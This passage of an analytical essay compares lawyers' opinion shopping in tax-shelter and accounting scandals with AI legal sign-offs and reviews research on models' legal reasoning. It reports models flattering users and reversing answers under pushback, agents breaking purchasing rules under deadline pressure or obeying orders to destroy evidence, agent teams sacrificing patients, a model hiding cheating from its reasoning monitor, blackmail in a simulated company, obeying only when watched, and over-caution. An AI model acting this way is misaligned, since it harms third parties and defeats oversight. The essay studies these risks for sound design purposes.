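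Opinion shopping can raise a client's chance of getting a favorable letter more than bias does, even if no one lies. If 40% of neutral lawyers would approve a position, as with Spamann's justices, a client who asks three of them independently has a 78% chance of at least one approval. If loyalty raises each lawyer's chance of approving to 50%, the client's chance rises only to 88%.

Honest bias could therefore explain much of the optimism about disputed law in the BLIPS, COBRA and cum-ex letters, but not the false facts in the Jenkens and Maple letters.

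Much of the conduct in these cases, such as not asking the client questions, falls somewhere between honest bias and lying. The experiments with lawyers and law students don't test this, because the researchers gave every participant the facts. An experiment that recorded how often lawyers chose to ask the client an awkward question would come closer to how these letters were written.

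## What the cases predict for AI legal sign-offs

A company can now ask an AI system whether a plan is lawful. An AI legal sign-off is an AI system's conclusion that a plan is lawful, which a person or another AI system then acts on. It can serve much the same purpose as an opinion letter without anyone having to sign it.

### Who signs and who is liable

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) reports that by early 2025 companies were selling a fast-growing range of legal products built on the leading language models, and the American Bar Association was pointing lawyers to the same models for brief writing. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) calls the use of AI in law firms, courts and government extensive. It also describes a founder who leaves a new company's work to unsupervised AI agents. One agent copies material from websites, another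 searches patent databases for product ideas, and a third writes forecasts for investors. These tasks raise questions about terms of service, patents and misrepresentation. If nobody asks a lawyer, the agents' own judgment is the company's only legal review.

A lawyer who drafts a letter with AI and signs it is still the opinion giver and is responsible for it. When a company acts directly on an AI system's answer, there is no opinion giver to hold responsible. An AI agent is not a legal person that can be sued or prosecuted, and Kolt expects that it will be hard to hold the founder liable for what autonomous agents do. It is also unclear whether an AI sign-off could protect a client from penalties. The judges in *Long Term* and *Canal* asked whether the client had reasonably relied on professional advisers, and neither case involved software.

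The human cases suggest several things to look for in AI sign-offs. Most of the evidence about AI comes from 2025 and 2026, and little of it concerns work as complex as a tax opinion.

| Prediction | Human parallel | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusions lean towards whoever is asking | Spamann's students | supported, but weak in some models |
| Asking again finds a yes | Lehman's search for an opinion | supported for hard questions |
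| The system accepts the facts its principal supplies | BLIPS | supported |
| Training on user approval acts as a fee does | PwC's letter for Chesapeake | untested in law |
| Responsibility thins out among several agents | KPMG's reviewers | supported in programming, untested in law |
| Written reasons leave out the real ones | KPMG's letters and emails | supported in one test, mostly contradicted in another |
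| A principal who insists gets its way | Loews and Skadden | contradicted for some models when the order is plainly criminal |
| Without a licence or fear of prison, a system approves more than a lawyer would | none | untested |

### Conclusions that favour the asker

A client who orders an opinion letter usually gives the lawyer only one side of the argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how a one-sided argument affects an AI system's legal decisions. They had 20 model set-ups decide 15 cases from the facts alone, all of which had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland. They then supplied an argument for the opposite result, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In one version the model saw only the facts and the argument. In the other it also saw its own first answer, with the argument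 as the user's reply.

The table shows how often the argument reversed the original answer, for six of the models with their reasoning turned on or set higher.

| Model | Argument alone | Argument as a reply to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 74% | 46% |
| Magistral Small | 86% | 92% |
| Qwen3-32B | 93% | 69% |

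The second version resembles how Loews's general counsel pushed back on Baker Botts's first answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its view when it read the argument fresh, but changed its answer in more than half the trials when a user pushed back. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, which they trace to training for helpfulness. Changing an answer isn't always a mistake, since these were hard questions and a good argument should sometimes persuade. But a client only argues with an answer it doesn't like, so nearly all these reversals would favor the client.

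Hearing both sides largely removed the pressure to agree with one user, but the outcome still depended on which model had written the arguments. The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered. The strongest advocate model beat the weakest in 63% to just over 90% of trials, depending on the judging model.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, come closer to Spamann's experiment with law students. They had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, summarise 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. The measured tilt was small. In criminal cases, summaries for the defence included favourable facts at a rate one to four percentage points higher than unfavourable ones. When the models were given no role, the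 difference was about five points.

Human readers noticed more slant. Three people with Swiss legal training judged all of o1's defence summaries favourable to the defence, but fewer than 20% of its prosecution summaries, though they read only five criminal cases. The slant may lie more in emphasis than in which facts a summary includes. It is also partly due to the prompt, which told the model to give arguments that supported the client.

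An agent that checks its own plans faces a stronger version of the same pressure. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant. The instructions mentioned a state environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier with the environmental certificate charged $5,200, and the cheapest without it charged $2,800. Across the basic conditions, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time.

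Pressure from inside the company lowered those figures sharply. When the instructions described the rule neutrally and mentioned a small fine, every model fell to 9% or less after an employee cited a deadline. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user asked restored only Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100%, and three models stayed at zero. John Lanning had put the same kind of pressure on KPMG's reviewers. However, the neutral wording gave the agents some excuse. Ten of the 12 were also open-weight models of the sort companies customise, so the strongest commercial systems might do better.

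### Asking again

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme wrote 500 questions from federal appeal cases in which one judge had dissented. They put each question to three models, 20 times each, in identical words and with settings meant to make the answers as repeatable as possible. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers about which side should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis. The answers differed only in the weight given to each argument.

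Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are steadier. When Suttle and Lillis supplied only the facts, the strongest models gave their usual answer to a case about 90% to 97% of the time. A client who wanted the unusual answer could still get it by asking repeatedly. If a model gave that answer 7% of the time on every question, ten attempts would have about a 52% chance of producing it at least once. In practice, the unusual answers probably cluster on a few questions, where they would be easier to get.

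Rewording a question is a better way to get a different answer from a model than repeating it. Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which has no legal significance. This changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14% to 17% for GPT-5.1, and 58% for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested nine phrasings of the same questions of interpretation and found every model inconsistent. For two versions of a Llama model, one change of wording moved the share of "covered" answers by 44 and 46 percentage points. The paper warns of "prompt shopping". A user can reword a prompt in seconds, whereas Lehman needed a new law firm and a different country's law to change its question.

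A client can also switch models. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's tests, pairs of models agreed on 70% to 79% of answers, so someone who disliked one model's answer had a fair chance of getting a different one from another. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave 500 invented criminal cases to 20 newer models playing jurors with varied profiles. All the answers matched in only three cases, though the researchers designed the cases to be contestable.

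All of these tests use hard questions, which make disagreement more likely, because easy ones would show little. A system that gives inconsistent answers about split appeal decisions may be perfectly consistent about a filing deadline. But clients bought shelter opinions on questions where lawyers could disagree, and on those questions, seeking more opinions raises the chance of getting a favourable one, whether from lawyers or AI systems.

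### Facts from the client

A consultation gives a lawyer the chance to discover that the client's story is wrong. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on this with 461 cases drawn from Chinese and American judgments. A simulated client told the story as that party believed it. The AI lawyer could not see the court's findings. It could speak to the client up to ten times and then had to write a legal memo. On average, the client's account differed from the court's findings on about 69% of the facts in a case, and the lawyer could find or infer the truth by asking.

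| Score out of 1 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts collected | 0.837 | 0.732 | 0.730 |
| Necessary questions asked | 0.576 | 0.399 | 0.355 |
| Facts handled correctly in the memo | 0.583 | 0.518 | 0.531 |
| Legal points addressed | 0.541 | 0.425 | 0.348 |
| Memo's claims supported by the conversation | 0.934 | 0.841 | 0.873 |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall legal reasoning score, 0.562, which is the average of its third and fourth scores. The models invented relatively little, as the last row shows. Their memos matched what the client had told them, much as KPMG's letters matched the statements its clients had signed.

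In a dispute over performance pay, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 collected 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claim, but it handled only 10% of the facts correctly and addressed none of the required legal points. It accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without determining whether any contract or policy promised the bonus.

The models did worse with clients who said little or deferred to the lawyer than with clients who argued. A principal who wants a sign-off may therefore not need to lie, because the model will ask too few questions about a short, vague account. In one case with an evasive client, Kimi K2.6 filled the gaps itself and treated unknown facts as if they supported the claim.

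Zhang and colleagues report no scores for human lawyers on the same cases, so the results can't show that an AI system is more credulous than a partner at a law firm. The models also had no documents to check, but they could have asked more questions. Most asked fewer than half of the questions the legal experts thought necessary.

Supplying false law seems to work as well as supplying false facts. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave models passages of European Union law with alterations such as changed dates or exceptions. The prompt allowed the models to discount anything that looked misleading, but they tended to follow the official-looking text over what they had learned in training, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) had already found that models gave plausible answers to legal questions with false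 premises.

### User approval as a fee

PwC could collect its $800,000 from Chesapeake only by giving a "should" opinion. An AI model collects no fee, but developers commonly train models on people's preferences between answers. If people prefer to hear that their plan is lawful, this training rewards approval. A fee gives a lawyer a reason to approve one client's deal, but a bias learned in training would affect every user, including those who want to know the risks.

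Molfetta and colleagues blame this kind of training for sycophancy in general. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. It also cites a "perverse incentive" for users to seek out systems that mislead them. A developer that trained its model to disappoint users more often could lose them to a competitor, just as Schwarcz feared a law firm could lose clients by withholding an opinion they expected.

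Developers can also train models to be less sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it was sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) mentions the withdrawal and a later training signal aimed at the problem. Nobody can retrain the whole legal profession in a few weeks.

The direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, only one of them on user approval, and ask both about the same doubtful transactions. Until someone publishes such a comparison for legal answers, the parallel between user approval and lawyers' fees is plausible but untested.

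### Responsibility in teams of agents

KPMG divided the review of BLIPS among specialists, and the partner who approved the shelter relied on their having "completed" it. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in teams of Anthropic's Claude models. A manager agent split a programming job into eight parts and gave one each to eight coding agents that could not message one another.

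One job was to write a program that decided which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of the cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, because 28 patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost about $1,445 a patient on average. The agents had to choose which goal to miss.

Teams sacrificed the patients more often than a single agent running the same model. The share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams with Mythos Preview, 36 points lower with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 points lower with Opus 4.6. For two less capable models, the gaps were only one and five points. In a second job, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points.

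Another model then read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team on the sepsis task. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to four points, so diffusion of responsibility accounts for most of the gap. The link was much weaker for the news recommender.

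Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions mentioned safety. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any part, and to add a written statement of the safety requirements. More reviewers would probably not have stopped BLIPS either.

The closest task to legal work in the study was a set of ten consulting proposals, some for clients who wanted help with predatory lending or evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, and to some extent Opus 4.7, teams of agents wrote less ethical proposals than single agents did. The other models showed smaller gaps. No team in the study reviewed a transaction for legality, and every model came from one company.

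### Written reasons

Investigators could reconstruct how KPMG approved BLIPS because its emails recorded doubts that its opinion letters left out. The closest equivalent for an AI system is the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes an experiment that penalised a model during training when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning but still cheated often. A firm that punished staff for putting doubts in emails might expect a similar result.

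*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that step-by-step reasoning reduces sycophancy but can also mask it. In the purchasing test, by contrast, 96% of the 6,743 choices that broke the rule came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation, and in most of these the model openly overrode it. The violations with no mention of the regulation were not concentrated in the least compliant models. Mistral Small and Qwen 3.5 Flash were among the most compliant but had the highest rates of such omissions, at 7.4% and 6.6% of their violations.

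Even a candid explanation may not help a reader much. Suttle and Lillis noticed that a model's final choice of winner occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it. When a model gave contradictory answers, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's expert found the reasoning for each one sound. A reader who sees only one of those answers can't tell that another attempt might have reached the opposite conclusion.

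### The case against the analogy

Unlike the lawyers in these cases, a model earns no fee, gains nothing from either answer, and has no colleagues whose bonuses depend on it. Daugerdas made about $95 million from his shelters, and a partner who refuses to sign may lose a client.

However, an agent can still weigh its principal's likely penalty against the gain from breaking a rule. In the purchasing test, Gemini 3 Flash always chose a certified supplier when the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, exactly the price difference between the suppliers, it chose a certified one only 34% of the time. With a likely audit and a larger fine, it always did so again. Ritchie had made the same kind of calculation about KPMG's failure to register its shelters. But nine of the 12 models still complied at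 least 84% of the time when the audit was unlikely and the fine was small, and five of those always complied.

The best argument against the analogy is that anyone with access to a model can test the model. Nobody could have asked Brown and Wood to write the BLIPS letter a thousand times, with the IRS as the client in half of them. Suttle and Lillis ran 24,000 trials in their main experiment, and Blair-Stanek and Van Durme questioned each of three models 10,000 times. A company or a regulator could measure a system's bias before relying on it, which is impossible with a law firm whose refusals are confidential.

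A test result on one task may not carry over to another, as the difference between Mythos Preview's largest and smallest gaps shows. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which examines proposals for AI that obeys the law, warns that an agent might obey only while it thinks it is being monitored. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat to reduce this risk.

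A law firm always knows who its client is, but a user can question a model without revealing who they are. This should reduce sycophancy, because *SWAY* (2026) cites experiments in which models were more sycophantic towards statements than questions, and more so when the user wrote in the first person. A neutral question about "Company A" would remove both cues, but it would not always hide what the user wants. Cho and colleagues expect models to infer a user's role from earlier conversations, and any description of BLIPS makes it obvious who wants the $20 million loss.

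Checking also seems to work better on some models than it did on the professionals. KPMG took a second look at BLIPS and approved it. When a user neutrally asked the purchasing assistant to double-check, 80% to 100% of its compliant choices stayed compliant, and many of its noncompliant choices became compliant.

Some models also refuse their principal's orders outright. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) had a fictional chief executive order AI agents to destroy evidence of fraud and violence, ten times per model. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 refused every time, Amazon's Nova 2 and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 always obeyed, and Grok 4 obeyed half the time. These results are weaker evidence of how models would treat tax shelters, because deleting evidence of a crime is plainly wrong, while the *Helmer* argument for COBRA was respectable.

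A model could also be too strict and reject lawful plans. Most opinion letters support ordinary business, and a model that treated every tax saving as suspect would be useless for that work. None of these experiments measured how often a model rejects a complicated but lawful transaction. Excessive caution might make permissive answers more common, if frustrated users switched to whichever model refused least.

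### What restrains a lawyer and not a model

A lawyer who signs a false opinion can lose their licence and reputation and, like Daugerdas and Johannemann, spend years in prison, but a model faces none of these penalties. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues more generally that incentives, monitoring and enforcement, the usual ways of controlling an agent, might not work on systems that make hard-to-interpret decisions and act at great speed and scale. The model's developer has a reputation and can be sued, but one bad sign-off among millions of answers is unlikely to hurt the developer much.

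It is hard to say how much protection this removes. The threat of punishment did not stop Daugerdas, and the SEC went almost 20 years without enforcing its reporting rule for lawyers. But the American lawyers Lehman approached may have refused to give it an opinion because they feared for themselves or their firm, and such refusals rarely leave a record.

Punishing companies may still influence the AI agents that work for them. In the purchasing test, when the instructions said another company had been fined, Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rose from 8% to 92% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 12% to 80%. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model, barely changed. No comparable experiment has given lawyers and AI systems the same doubtful transaction and counted how many of each would sign.

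## How AI legal review could be built to resist the client

A developer can partly decide in advance how an AI system treats a client who wants a favorable opinion. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

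"Law-Following AI" contrasts an AI designed to obey the law with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever that helps the principal and it expects to get away with it. A henchman can look law-abiding for a long time, because many crimes aren't worth the risk. In his memo on registering KPMG's shelters, Ritchie reasoned as a henchman would, by weighing the penalties against the fees.

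The proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues focuses on the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and the law on civil wrongs, and doesn't require AI agents to obey every law perfectly. They think the case is strongest for agents that do government work, and they are unsure about private companies, which bought most of the opinions in these cases. Tax evasion and securities fraud are crimes, so the proposal would presumably cover the worst letters, but it might not cover an aggressive reading of an accounting standard.

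### When the law is unclear

Before an agent can refuse an illegal plan, it has to work out whether the plan is illegal. O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle on a method. An agent that trusted its own reading of the law might act on conclusions that hardly any lawyer shares. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, as long as it ignores improper ways of winning, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or getting a presidential pardon.

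A "more likely than not" letter also predicts how a court would rule, so this method shares some of its weaknesses. Courts rarely ruled on shelters, and some rules that bind governments never reach a court. O'Keefe and colleagues also want a way to tell a good-faith reading of the law from a rationalization, but they don't yet have one.

Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes a technique that might help, the argument graph, which lays out each step of a legal argument and what supports it. In a graph of the BLIPS opinion, the client's expectation of profit would be a step supported only by the client's signature.

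### The Counselor procedure

O'Keefe had already sketched a procedure for doubtful cases in a blog post, *Law-Following AI 1* (2022). An agent that wants to do something for its principal goes through these steps:

1. If the action is clearly illegal, the agent doesn't do it.
2. If the action may be illegal, the agent gives a separate adviser, the Counselor, all the relevant information "in an unbiased way".
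3. The Counselor gives an opinion on the expected legal consequences.
4. The agent weighs those consequences against the benefit to its principal, and decides.
5. If the action is neither clearly nor possibly illegal, the agent goes ahead without asking.

The Counselor could be a human lawyer, though O'Keefe expects software to eventually do at least part of the job. The Counselor has to imagine an ideal dispute in which everyone knows the relevant facts and neither side has better lawyers.

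This would remove much of what shelter clients were paying for. The chance that the IRS never looks at a tax return would no longer matter. Johannemann's letters for Maple, which depended on the tax office's ignorance, would have been useless. The Counselor also has no fee that depends on giving a favorable answer.

But the agent still describes the plan, as KPMG did when it wrote its clients' statements for them. O'Keefe admits in a footnote that an agent seeking a mild opinion might hide what it knows or intends, and that the Counselor might be part of the same system as the agent. The agent also decides whether to ask for an opinion at all. An agent as incurious as Ed Grieb was about Lehman's American bonds might go straight to step 5 without asking.

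Step 4 is the most worrying, because it repeats Ritchie's calculation. Ritchie expected $360,000 in fees from an average OPIS deal, against a penalty of at most $31,000 for not registering it. If the law clearly required registration, step 1 would stop the agent. But Ritchie also thought the guidance was unclear. If there was a 50% chance that the law required registration, the expected penalty was at most $15,500, even if detection was certain. An agent that only compared that penalty with the fees would not register.

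O'Keefe wanted agents to give legal risks extra weight. In this example, the agent would have to count each dollar of penalty as more than $23 before it changed its decision. Setting a maximum chance of illegality that no benefit can outweigh would be safer. The agent could still lower its estimate to stay under the limit, as the tax practitioners did in Cuccia, Hackenbrack and Nelson's experiment.

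### One request, asked in two ways

Suppose Lehman's finance staff had asked such an agent in 2007, "May we book this repurchase as a sale?" The agent could forward a narrow question about the contract, or it could describe the whole plan and the people who would read the accounts.

| | Narrow question | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|
| What the Counselor receives | the standard contract, and the assumption that the London company owns liquid bonds | also where the bonds come from, the quarter-end timing, the extra cost, and what Lehman tells investors about repos |
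| What it has to answer | Is the transfer a sale under English law? | May Lehman report less debt because of this transfer? |
| Likely answer | yes | yes under English law, doubtful for the American bonds, arguable on the accounting, and probably misleading without disclosure |
| Expected legal consequences | almost none | claims from investors and regulators |
| What the agent does | goes ahead | discloses the trades, or borrows in the ordinary way |

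In the narrow version, the Counselor makes no mistake, and Lehman gets more or less the letter that Linklaters wrote. The instruction to hand over all the relevant facts doesn't help, because the agent has chosen the question that determines which facts are relevant. A better instruction would define the action as everything the principal intends to do with the answer.

In the wider version, the Counselor could approve the trades on condition that Lehman published the amounts and its duty to buy the bonds back. Lehman would then pay more than for an ordinary repo and get nothing for the extra cost, so it would probably no longer want the trades. Enron and Citigroup answered Vinson and Elkins's objection to the Sundance deal by adding one more contract, but a requirement to tell outsiders the truth is harder to get around.

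Even so, the agent might ignore the advice. By early 2008 Lehman's managers badly wanted lower reported leverage, and an agent that weighed this benefit against a lawsuit some years away could still have gone ahead.

### Choosing the reviewer and recording the questions

In Gujarat, auditors reported more pollution when the factories no longer chose or paid them. Similarly, the auditor, lender or tax authority that will rely on an AI legal sign-off could choose the reviewing system. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some high-risk systems should need certification by a government body or an approved third party. Insurers are another possibility, since they would pay for some of the losses. But sceptics at the Cambridge workshop pointed out that insurance doesn't seem to have improved cybersecurity much.

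Having someone other than the client choose the reviewer deals with fee pressure and stops clients from picking a firm they know is friendly. It would have done little about the Linklaters letter, which was probably right on the question it answered.

A record of every question and refusal would make opinion shopping visible. In the earlier example, honest firms misjudge one deal in ten. If a client can ask up to three of them and show only a yes, the reader can be about 79% sure that the deal is sound. That confidence falls to 10% if a record shows that two firms refused first. It rises to 90% if the record shows that the first firm said yes, so clients with good deals benefit from the record too.

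A client's exchanges with an AI reviewer are easy to record because they are already text. But the client could try different wordings on a private copy of the same model until one worked, then put only that wording to the official reviewer, so the record would show a single question and a favourable answer. The reviewer should therefore take the facts from the client and write the question itself, and it should preferably be a model that clients can't download.

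### Checking the facts and naming the readers

Neither remedy helps if the facts are false, as they were in the Jenkens and Maple letters. To catch false facts, the reviewer needs its own access to the records instead of the agent's summary. A reviewer who checked the closing dates of the first 66 BLIPS deals at KPMG would have seen that every investor left early. Comparing Maple's options with market prices would have shown that they were mispriced.

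A client's records can be incomplete. A reviewer searching Enron's files might have found no trace of Fastow's oral promise to Citigroup. A reviewer who could also question Citigroup would have had a better chance, because the bank had noted the promise on an internal form.

The client should also have to say who will rely on the answer. This would have been most useful for Vinson and Elkins's true issuance letters and the Linklaters opinion, where the problem was how someone else used a narrow conclusion. A reviewer that knows an auditor is waiting for the answer can state plainly what the answer doesn't cover. This is easy to require, but its effect depends on the reader. Arthur Andersen had Vinson and Elkins's letters and accepted them anyway.

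### Agreed rules of interpretation

Where the law is unclear, reviewers could agree beforehand on how to read it. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested this idea on 56 rules adapted from the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They had five AI models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations.

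The researchers then told all five models to interpret the rules using the same method. They tried 12 methods based on those judges use, including a narrow one that sticks to the text and a broad one that considers the rule's purpose. Sharing a method generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules, although for one of them only a few methods helped.

The researchers also had a model rewrite five vague rules, and measured how much a single judge model's judgments varied across the 12 methods. A score of 0 means the judgments all agree, and 1 means they split evenly. For a rule about minimising threats to humanity, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.033 after the rewrite.

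Some of this agreement may have come from making the rules less demanding. The original rule on torture required the model to "discourage and oppose" it, while the new version only forbids the model to promote or condone it. The score fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and most of the people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning. But a tax lawyer would see one, because a duty to oppose something is much stronger than a duty not to support it.

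He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent readings may not match what a rule's author intended. They also tested principles for chatbots, not statutes. For tax shelters, the choice of interpretive method could determine the outcome. Reviewers who all read the tax code literally might unanimously approve COBRA because of *Helmer*, while reviewers who looked for the code's purpose would probably reject it.

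The Cambridge workshop left open whether an AI agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Katalina Hernandez Delgado argues in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that both options are bad, because an agent that follows the letter will look for the nearest plan that technically complies, while one that follows the spirit needs the kind of moral judgment that law-following AI was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument seems too pessimistic about tax, where the economic substance doctrine gives courts a test of purpose, though a vague one.

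### Cost and over-caution

O'Keefe and colleagues accept that agents would be far less efficient if they had to consult a human lawyer about every legal question, so their proposal depends on AI systems becoming good at legal reasoning. Even then, checking the facts would take time and money. Someone spending $1.4 million on a tax shelter could afford a full review, but a shopkeeper with a question about a lease could not. Reserving full review for large sums and for answers that outsiders will rely on would be sensible. But any exemption gives the agent a reason to describe its plan as routine.

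A strict reviewer could also enforce the law more thoroughly than anyone wants. Lawfare notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that rarely enforced rules could suddenly constrain people. Kolt and colleagues consider the possibility of resisting the law one of the law's strengths, because breaking the law is sometimes right and settled interpretations need to be challenged.

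Tax rules already let a taxpayer with substantial authority for a position avoid the ordinary penalty, even if the chance of winning is perhaps 40%. A reviewer that blocked every position with less than a 50% chance would remove that option and give courts fewer chances to clarify the law. On contested questions, it would be better for the reviewer to state the odds and insist on disclosure, so that the client could take the risk openly. Chesapeake did roughly this when it disclosed its deal on its 1999 return.

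### Confidentiality and advocacy

A record of refusals would make some clients afraid to ask for advice. An AI user could switch to a system that keeps no record, much as British barristers thought promoters would turn to oral advice.

One compromise is to seal the record and open it only if the client uses an approval to persuade an auditor or avoid a penalty. A client that drops its plan after being refused approval would keep its privacy, which seems right because it has complied with the law. The compromise works only if auditors and tax authorities reject approvals that come without a record.

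Clients are also entitled to an advocate. A company in a dispute with the tax authority needs the best honest case for its position, and a reviewer built to resist the client can't provide it. The obvious solution is to have one system argue for the plan and another judge it. The judging system should also receive the opposing case, which made models much less sycophantic in Suttle and Lillis's tests.

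Some participants in the Cambridge workshop preferred a model in which an AI system owes duties of loyalty to many people at once, possibly including the general public. This model fits Enron or Lehman better than one in which an agent serves a single principal, because investors and creditors bore the losses. But a system that balances so many interests has wide discretion, and its clients would find it hard to predict.

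### Who sets the reviewer's reading

If thousands of agents follow the same reading of the law, whoever sets that reading has a lot of power. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine one federal trial judge who could change the reading for every law-following agent at once. They suggest that a panel of judges, drawn at random from around the country, should hear such disputes first. For private companies, the developer might well choose the reading by default. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to be able to see such legal design decisions.

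Law firms that rely on the same AI reviewer would also share its mistakes. If every American law firm that Lehman approached had used the same reviewer, and it had wrongly said yes, none would have refused. A client whose lawful deal was wrongly rejected would have nowhere else to go. Several independent reviewers, assigned at random and with a right of appeal, would reduce both risks. However, they would also give the client more chances to get a yes, which would make the record of refusals even more important.

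### Reviewers that behave well only in tests

Hernandez Delgado's main worry is "performative compliance", her term for obeying the law only when watched. She cites as evidence a 2025 Anthropic experiment that put 16 leading models in a simulated company. All the major models did something harmful in at least some runs, such as blackmailing an executive, and explicit instructions not to do so only partly stopped them.

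She concludes that a single certificate before release can't be enough, and that developers should retest a system whenever its tools or working conditions change. She also points out that the legal system doesn't assume all citizens obey the law, so regulators shouldn't assume it of AI agents.

Testers could slip invented transactions with known flaws into a reviewer's ordinary work, much as engineers in Gujarat re-checked readings without warning. They would have to keep inventing new ones, because a model that has read the Senate's report on BLIPS may recognise and reject a thinly disguised copy but still approve a new shelter.
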